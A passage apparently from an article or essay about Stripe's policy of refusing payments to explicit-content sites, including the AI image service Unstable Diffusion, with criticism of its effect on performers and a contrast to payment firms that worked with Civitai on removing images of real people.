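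Stabile objected to the financial harm to performers as much as the limits on speech. Performers who can't use Stripe end up with services that take a much larger share of their income, in what Stabile called a "financial red light district". Stripe expressed some sympathy for this view in 2016, when Lyon wrote that "the world doesn’t need more gatekeepers".

The case for refusing payments is strongest where a site makes sexual images of real people, but Stripe's rule restricts explicit content regardless of consent. Unstable Diffusion would be ineligible for a Stripe account even if it blocked every image of a real person. The specialist companies that negotiated with Civitai gave it a better incentive, because they were willing to consider a site with adult content if it first removed depictions of real people.
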